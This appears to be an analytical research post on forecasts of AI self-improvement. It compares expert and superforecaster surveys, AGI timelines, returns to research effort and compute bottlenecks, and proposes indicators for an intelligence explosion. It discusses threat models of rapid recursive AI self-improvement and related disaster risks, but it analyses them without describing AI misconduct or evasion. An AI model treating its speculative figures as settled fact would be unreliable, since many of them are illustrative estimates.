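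That conclusion is too strong because it considers only one of the two possible results. Suppose both groups gave AI a 30% chance of beating people at such projects. For their unconditional forecasts to be 20% and 8%, the experts would have to forecast 19.8% if AI fails to beat people, and the superforecasters 3.7%. The gap between the groups would shrink to 2.5 points if AI succeeds and grow to 16 if it fails. Weighted by probability, the average gap would be 12 points, the same as now. The calculation is rough because group medians don't have to follow the formula that one person's forecasts must. Still, the pilot shows only that a positive result would bring the groups closer together. That result would also make them less sure, raising their average uncertainty from 0.117 to 0.155.

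Nearly all of the convergence came from the superforecasters, whose median rose by ten points while the experts' rose by half a point. The experts' small shift is odd, but they may have already expected AI to reach this level, so assuming it would have given them almost no new information. Both groups gave that reason for ignoring a similar result on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks. Many participants thought AI would master it by 2027 anyway, and one called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Others doubted that the benchmark measured the right thing, since its tasks are few and fixed, and companies may train for them unintentionally.

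Alternatively, the experts may have thought that AI could do month-long projects without speeding up progress much before 2029. But the pilot's experts also thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. So this explanation holds only if they saw a large difference between completing a month-long project and replacing the person who does it. That is plausible, because a researcher also decides which projects are worth doing. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical than the experts about acceleration, even if AI could replace researchers.

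The result might also come from using the median. With eight people, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so the other six could change their forecasts a great deal without moving it. A single forecaster could also have caused the rise in the superforecasters' median. If the middle two of the ten forecasts were both 8% and the next highest was 28%, one of those two forecasters could have raised the median to 18% by moving above 28%.

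### Energy, disasters and the meaning of "threefold"

Experts and superforecasters in the pilot differed most on what faster AI would do to the world. METR chose four extreme events as signs of very rapid growth or instability. They included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

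By the Brier measure, this disagreement is at least twice as large as the one about acceleration. The groups' odds differ by a factor of at least 44, compared with about three for acceleration. Comparing odds is more useful for events this rare and serious.

The experts' answers are surprisingly high given their own forecast of acceleration. If the deadlines were the same, a person who gives acceleration a 20% chance and thinks it would lead to a given event 60% of the time gets only 12 percentage points of probability from acceleration. To reach 18%, she must also give the event a 7.5% chance if there is no acceleration. That is a bold forecast for the energy events, because world energy consumption normally changes by a few per cent a year. However, the two medians may come from different people, and the individual answers might be more coherent than this.

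When participants were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap between them widened in percentage points. For example, if both groups doubled their forecasts, 18% and 0.5% would become 36% and 1%, and the Brier disagreement would be four times as large.

The groups also interpreted the condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The superforecasters were split on whether it did. Suppose two people agree that the chance of some disaster is 40% with AGI and 1% without it. One thinks a threefold acceleration must involve AGI and answers 40%. The other thinks it would involve AGI half the time and answers 20.5%. Their answers differ only because they interpret the condition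 differently.

This can explain part of the gap in the conditional forecasts, but not the gap in the forecasts that didn't assume an acceleration. The superforecasters' written reasons suggest that they and the experts also disagreed about what would happen. The superforecasters thought that technical and physical barriers would prevent such abrupt changes, and that people would step in to stop the worst of them. They also doubted the experts' view that AGI would transform energy use.

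### Larger panels

METR wanted to explore the disagreement about social effects before expanding the pilot to a larger and more representative sample. The closest larger survey is the fourth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which covered AI research and development in November and December 2025. Its published highlights include forecasts of things that fast self-improvement would probably change, but no forecast of a threefold acceleration.

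Experts and superforecasters differed little in their forecasts of very small, highly valued companies and of data-centre capacity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion, which would probably require AI to do most of their work. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Both groups gave it only a 5% chance by the end of 2027. For the capacity of the world's large data centres in 2030, the experts' central forecast was 92 gigawatts and the superforecasters' was 86, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experts' forecast implies growth of about 17% a year from 2024, which is consistent with the pilot participants' doubts about a surge in physical computing power.

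The institute points out that people can make similar forecasts for different reasons. Some panellists thought high valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without adding employees. Where the experts' forecasts differed from the other group's, the experts tended to predict more progress, as they had in the pilot.

In April and May 2026, the panel gave forecasts of AI's effect on society that were very different from the pilot's. The Forecasting Research Institute used the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by impact. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, while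 superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. The combined chance of level 9 or 10 was 35% for experts and 31.5% for superforecasters, a Brier disagreement of 0.0003 and a log-odds gap of 0.16.

A much larger panel nearly agreed on the chance of an enormous effect, while 18 people in the pilot differed by a factor of dozens. The pilot's experts may have been unusual, since METR invited some of them for their experience in forecasting AI, and people who do that work tend to take rapid progress seriously. The pilot's questions were also about specific, sudden events, and someone can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without believing that energy use will double in a year.

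In the larger panel, superforecasters also raised their forecasts more than experts did. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that offers a counterpart to the pilot's disaster questions. The survey asked for many risk forecasts under set scenarios of AI progress, so that analysts could partly isolate the danger that rapid progress adds. Both experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. This doesn't show that superforecasters abandoned the pilot's low figures, because the events differ from those in the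 pilot and 2050 leaves a long time for something to go wrong.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

Surveys that ask for probabilities give little idea of how people who build AI think about its self-improvement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

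Only two of the people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the others. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then becomes able to do research. Yet 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people had such doubts while also considering automated research an urgent risk. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

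Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, given enough computing power, because much of it is searching through possible settings for a model. A PhD student thought current language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Two people thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can already generate plenty.

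Views varied by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Former company researchers had mixed views. One exception within the companies was a researcher who expected self-improvement to arrive gradually rather than suddenly start working one day.

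Participants explained the split in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. These explanations may all be true, but they don't settle which group is right about the technology.

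The split seems to conflict with LEAP's early results, where Murphy and colleagues found that experts' professions explained very little of their disagreement. But a computer scientist at a university and one at OpenAI have the same profession, so comparing professions could miss a difference between employers. The interviews are also much weaker evidence on this point. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten participants through personal contacts and other participants' suggestions, and most of the rest through papers or workshops on related subjects. Academics who never think about self-improvement probably had little chance of being included, so the real gap between universities and companies could be wider than the one in the study.

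Some of the counts are also uncertain. One author identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude model sorted participants into several of the categories. The abstract says 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves. In the detailed results, 20 people addressed the question clearly. Only ten of them expected this, while six gave mixed answers and four expected public release.

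The definitions were so loose that participants who seemed to agree might have answered a forecasting question differently. Field and colleagues defined automated AI research systems as those that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. They chose this wording to avoid steering people towards the stricter definition in earlier work, which requires AI to be able to replace any remote research worker. If METR is right about Anthropic, systems that meet the loose definition already exist. Their definition of an intelligence explosion includes "exponential growth in AI capabilities", but anything that doubles every year grows exponentially, and effective compute was growing at least that fast long before AI could do research. A participant who accepted the possibility of an explosion may have had in mind the present trend, the pilot's threefold acceleration or something far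 faster. The interviewers didn't collect probabilities, so we can't use a formula to measure how far the participants disagree.

### An automated coder in 2031, AGI in 2050

Forecasters seem to disagree most sharply about dates. The AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) and LEAP's experts have given dates decades apart, but for different milestones.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best human coder. These tasks include programming an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run, and the system wouldn't need to be good at other work, such as law or accounting.

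LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of LEAP's panellists must agree that it exists. A footnote in the institute's report instead describes the milestone as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That standard is higher in comparing AI with the best humans, but lower in not requiring AI to meet the threshold in every occupation.

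| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | Automated coding | 2027 |
| AI Futures model | December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| AI Futures model | December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if panellists agree it exists before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
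| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* describes 2027 as the scenario's most likely year for automated coding, but also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the authors' own timelines were already longer when they published. Both can be true if the forecast has a long tail of later dates, because its median then falls after its most likely year. By December 2025, Kokotajlo's prediction was "around 2030".

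The 2031 and 2034 dates come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), a Japanese trade-press article. In the model, 2031 is the date for an automated coder, and the article says only that AGI-like abilities would begin to appear around then. But a reader who saw only the headline and compared it with LEAP's 2050 would find a 19-year disagreement about AGI.

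### How much of the gap is definition?

One way to remove the difference in milestones is to use the December model. Its later milestone, superintelligence, far exceeds human intelligence, so it requires more ability than LEAP's AGI. By the model's dates, an AI as capable as LEAP's AGI should arrive between May 2031 and July 2034. Using LEAP's milestone moves the AI Futures date by at most about three years, leaving a gap of about 16 years.

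The answer is very different if we start from the panel's forecasts. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, about 20 years before AGI. An automated coder is a much harder milestone than completing those tasks. If, for illustration, the panel expected one by 2035, the two sides would be only four years apart on coding, and the other 15 years of the 19-year gap would come from comparing an automated coder with AGI.

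Neither calculation is more correct. They differ because the AI Futures model predicts a short gap between automated coding and AI that can do every desk job, while the panel seems to expect a long one. The gap is short if AI that can code makes better AI quickly. Changing the definition therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about self-improvement, which is mostly about the time between the two milestones.

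LEAP's other requirements could add a delay unrelated to ability. A company might build a system that outperforms every professional but use it only for its own research, as many of Field and colleagues' participants expected companies to do. That system wouldn't count because it wouldn't be commercially available. Persuading half the panel could take even longer.

### Conditions and survey dates

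LEAP's date assumes that, before 2100, a majority of panellists will agree that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Removing the assumption therefore widens the gap between LEAP's date and AI Futures' by about seven years.

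The condition on the AI Futures side works in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival in 2027 of a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, an assumption the panel's forecast doesn't include. If an AI Futures author gives AI that beats top experts a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, her overall forecast is 70% of 50%, or 35%.

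Some of the present gap between the two groups may also come from when they answered. LEAP's panel gave its dates six months before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, which was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's latest change. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

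The methods Lifland and colleagues used in November give a range of dates for this researcher. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Simple extrapolations mostly give the second half of 2027, and one based on company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Most of these results rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it, so they aren't independent, but they show how much the date depends on the method when the evidence is roughly the same.

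Other forecasters read the report differently. thezvi gives less than even odds for 2027 but would be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. This disagreement is small compared with the ones above. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes some of the more alarmed reactions, including a remark by Ajeya Cotra of METR that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report was missing too much. It reports that even the people most worried about AI mostly expect extreme dangers to be a few years away, and that they belong to a small community. If several of them bring their dates forward after reading the same report, that is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would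 be.

A large disagreement remains even after allowing for differences in definitions and conditions. Adjusted for the invented 30% chance of a slowdown, the AI Futures author's forecast gives a 35% chance that AI better than top experts will arrive before 2028. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance that AGI, which requires less ability, will arrive by 2039, so the panel's chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 must be below 20%. The Brier disagreement is therefore at least 0.0056, and the log-odds gap is at least 0.77. If the panel's chance were 2%, the two measures would be 0.027 and 3.3.

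LEAP's panellists may revise their dates when the institute next asks, but their record suggests that most will do so gradually. Progress was rapid between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, yet 74% of those who answered both times changed their forecast of AI's impact by no more than one level on Silver's scale.

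## Which evidence could narrow the dispute over AI self-improvement

The AI Futures model and LEAP's panel disagree about the speed of self-improvement, and which is closer depends largely on whether AI researchers would find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists call the balance between the two the returns to research effort, or r. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

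### How r sets the pace

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive r from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Each doubling of research labour therefore produces r = λ/β doublings of software quality.

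If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies with A^(λ−β), so it increases as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1.

The table assumes that β is 1, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). It also assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double.

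| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 months | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 6 days | 1.2 years |

Even an r of 0.8 would bring enormous progress, though at a falling pace, because ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If r is 1.5, the doubling times never add up to more than 15.4 months, so under the equation the software becomes infinitely good by then. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come before that happens.

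### What the estimates can support

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, these estimates have central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, and after about 17 months AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today. This assumes that AI has already replaced all human researchers, that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

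Even within the central estimates, the time needed for a tenfold acceleration varies a lot. If β is 1, it is about nine months with an r of 1.9 and about two and a half years with an r of 1.2. The lower r also has to hold for much longer, because the software must become 100,000 times better before progress is ten times as fast, compared with 13 times better at 1.9.

The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Computing power was also growing quickly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high.

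Other errors could make r look too low. Most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, and one brilliant researcher may achieve things that many mediocre ones can't. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting the people who published in a field, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields. The estimates favour an r above 1, but they are too weak to persuade someone with good reasons to think it is lower.

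### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year and its staff can design 100 good ones. If AI produces 10,000 designs, the company can still test only 100 of them, so the extra designs help only if it chooses better ones to test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and how far the companies shifted from staff to chips in response shows how interchangeable the two are.

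Whitfill and Wu measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and chips. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and an r above 1 is enough for explosive growth. If σ is below 1, chips become a bottleneck. Explosive growth would then require improvements to get easier to find, so that even a fixed human staff could produce it. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

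Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gives a σ of 2.58. Because experiments have grown along with the models, they also run a version that counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power, and this gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

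Neither figure deserves much weight. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on that ratio, so the number never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong value for it wouldn't bias the results, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

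If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on the share of research progress that comes from computing power. If that share is half, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI argued that an acceleration could run for some time before computing power held it back, but knew of no good estimate of how long.

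Some improvements also help mainly in large models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computing power. If companies stopped adding chips, they would miss gains like this. But they may have found so many improvements of this kind because they were always planning bigger models. If so, a shortage of chips would lead them to look for other kinds.

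As a cheap way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power would provide much better evidence but would be expensive.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 80% of research work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90%. The share of tasks that only people can do may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, models this effect along with the extra research that better AI gets out of each chip. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

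There is little evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. This suggests that AI could automate judgement too. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

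Uneven automation could also cause a burst of progress that soon stops. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The computing power needed falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI made that step a thousand times as efficient, training would still be less than twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts". Someone measuring progress during one could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

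### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately, but leading models can take three months or more to train. Ord instead models progress in separate rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number can happen before any given date, so the software can't become infinitely good by then, however much each round adds. Infinite improvement in a finite time would require the rounds to keep getting shorter. If they took two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round can shrink towards zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time.

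That argument is stronger against infinite growth than against dangerously fast growth. If four successive three-month rounds improved the software 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, it would be more than 30,000 times better after a year. Ord finds a milder path plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast but steady rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and then levels off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

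In Ord's analysis, whether growth explodes depends on the whole future relationship between AI's ability and its rate of improvement, so an r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β. He recommends that companies report their generation times. A fall from months to weeks would remove one of the main reasons to expect a slow path.

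### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. In past data, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so each extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They set r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs, at 1 because both had been tripling every year. For the feedback to sustain itself, a model that is one point better must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

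Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at roughly 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. Meeting the 15% threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

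Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends heavily on the value of r. At 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. The comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as a research input, while Ho and Whitfill count only people.

The 9% is also an average, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If productivity rose only 1.3-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent gain would be about 20% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also leaves out the extra chips and data that companies can buy as better AI earns them more money.

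Feedback can be too weak to sustain itself and still speed up progress. If each improvement led to further improvements 0.6 times as large, which is the ratio of 9% to 15%, the total effect would be 2.5 times the original improvement (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...). METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback well below the level needed to sustain itself.

### What the laboratories report

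*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of how much AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation, and recommends combining them because each has weaknesses. The table lists some of these measures and a few others, with the results each side of the dispute should expect.

| Indicator | Who measures it | Latest figure | If an explosion is near | If bottlenecks hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
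| Share of approved code written by AI | Anthropic | Over 80% (May 2026) | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Nearly all within a few years | Levels off well below 100% |
| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic | METR | About twice the earlier pace (2026) | Keeps rising | Stays near two or falls back |
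| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 | Rises faster each year | Rises steadily or slows |
| Share of research compute that runs AI coders | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months (July 2026) | Rivals experiments | Stays far below experiments |
| Generation time | No regular public measure | Training runs of three months or more | Falls to weeks | Stays at months |

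The share of code written by AI gets the most attention, but it can no longer help narrow the dispute because both sides expect it to approach 100%. The share of R&D work done by AI is more useful. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This share could also keep rising without much effect on the pace of research if the remaining tasks are the bottlenecks.

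The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used by AI coders is hard to interpret without the starting share. It could be a rise from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%.

For now, the number of human researchers at a company is a poor guide to how close it is to automating AI research. Full automation would eventually reduce that number, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that researchers may become more valuable until then, because AI makes each of them more productive. A company that is hiring quickly could therefore be close to automating research or far from it.

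The test of whether Anthropic has doubled its pace is closer to what the two sides disagree about, but one estimate can't show that the doubling will last. METR's figure is very uncertain, and a growth spurt could double the pace for a year. A second estimate by the same method, a year or more later, would be much stronger evidence. A figure of 4 would be hard to reconcile with tight bottlenecks, and a figure of 1.2 would suggest that the first estimate reflected a spurt or an error.

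Capability indices rise faster when research speeds up, but not in proportion. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together imply a rise of about 17 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If algorithmic progress doubled its pace, to ninefold a year, the index would rise by about 24 points a year, only 1.4 times as fast. Ord points out a different problem with METR's time horizon, which could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

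### Two questions to ask now

The first question, about pace, is whether the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise at least 1.4 times as fast in 2027 as its average yearly rate over 2025 and 2026. The resolver uses Epoch AI's table as it stands on 1 March 2028, taking the highest score of any model released to the public by the end of each of 2024, 2026 and 2027. The question is void if Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index or says that it can no longer measure the best models reliably. The trend baseline gives a ratio of 1 between the two rates.

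Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer to a yes-or-no question is 70% likely to be yes if AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration, and 15% likely if it hasn't. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that it has should move to 82% after a yes and 26% after a no. Someone who starts at 5% should move to 20% after a yes and 2% after a no. The gap between them, now 45 points, would grow to about 63 after a yes and shrink to about 24 after a no. If each outcome is weighted by the average probability the two people give it, the gap would shrink to about 36 points on average.

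Both sides should revise their estimates by less than this if something else explains the result. A surge in training compute could produce a yes even if AI systems did none of the research. A no could come from a deliberate slowdown or from a company keeping its best model for its own research.

The second question is about the mechanism. Forecasters would give a distribution for the share of its 2027 R&D spending that a leading AI company will use to run AI systems that do research. A company that spends well divides its money among staff, experiments and these systems according to how much each contributes. Unlike counts of code, the share therefore shows how much these systems matter to progress.

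Cunningham and colleagues calculate the productivity gain from a one-point better model by multiplying this share by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3, which compares the value of a better model with that of running more copies. Even with a factor of 0.3, the share must be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. The factor comes from older studies of different tasks and models, so half is only a rough cutoff.

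The answer is the highest figure that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or an outside evaluator with access to their accounts, publishes by 30 June 2028. The figure covers the cost of running AI systems that write code, design experiments or analyse results for AI research, but not the cost of customer use, the experiments themselves or text that a model generates during its own training. If nobody publishes a figure, the question is void.

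If the share spent on AI researchers is above half, people who expect a shortage of experiments to block progress should become much less confident, since a company short of chips for experiments would be unlikely to spend so much on AI researchers. If the share is below a tenth, the feedback is at most a fifth of the threshold, and people who expect an explosion soon because AI writes most of the code should lower their forecasts. A share of around a quarter should change little.

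This question is much more likely than the first to end up void, because companies have commercial reasons to keep the figure private. Those that publish may be the ones with the most impressive numbers, so a single high figure shouldn't change forecasts for the whole industry very much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect figures on compute use in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. These totals would reveal less about any one company but would avoid the bias from companies choosing whether to publish.
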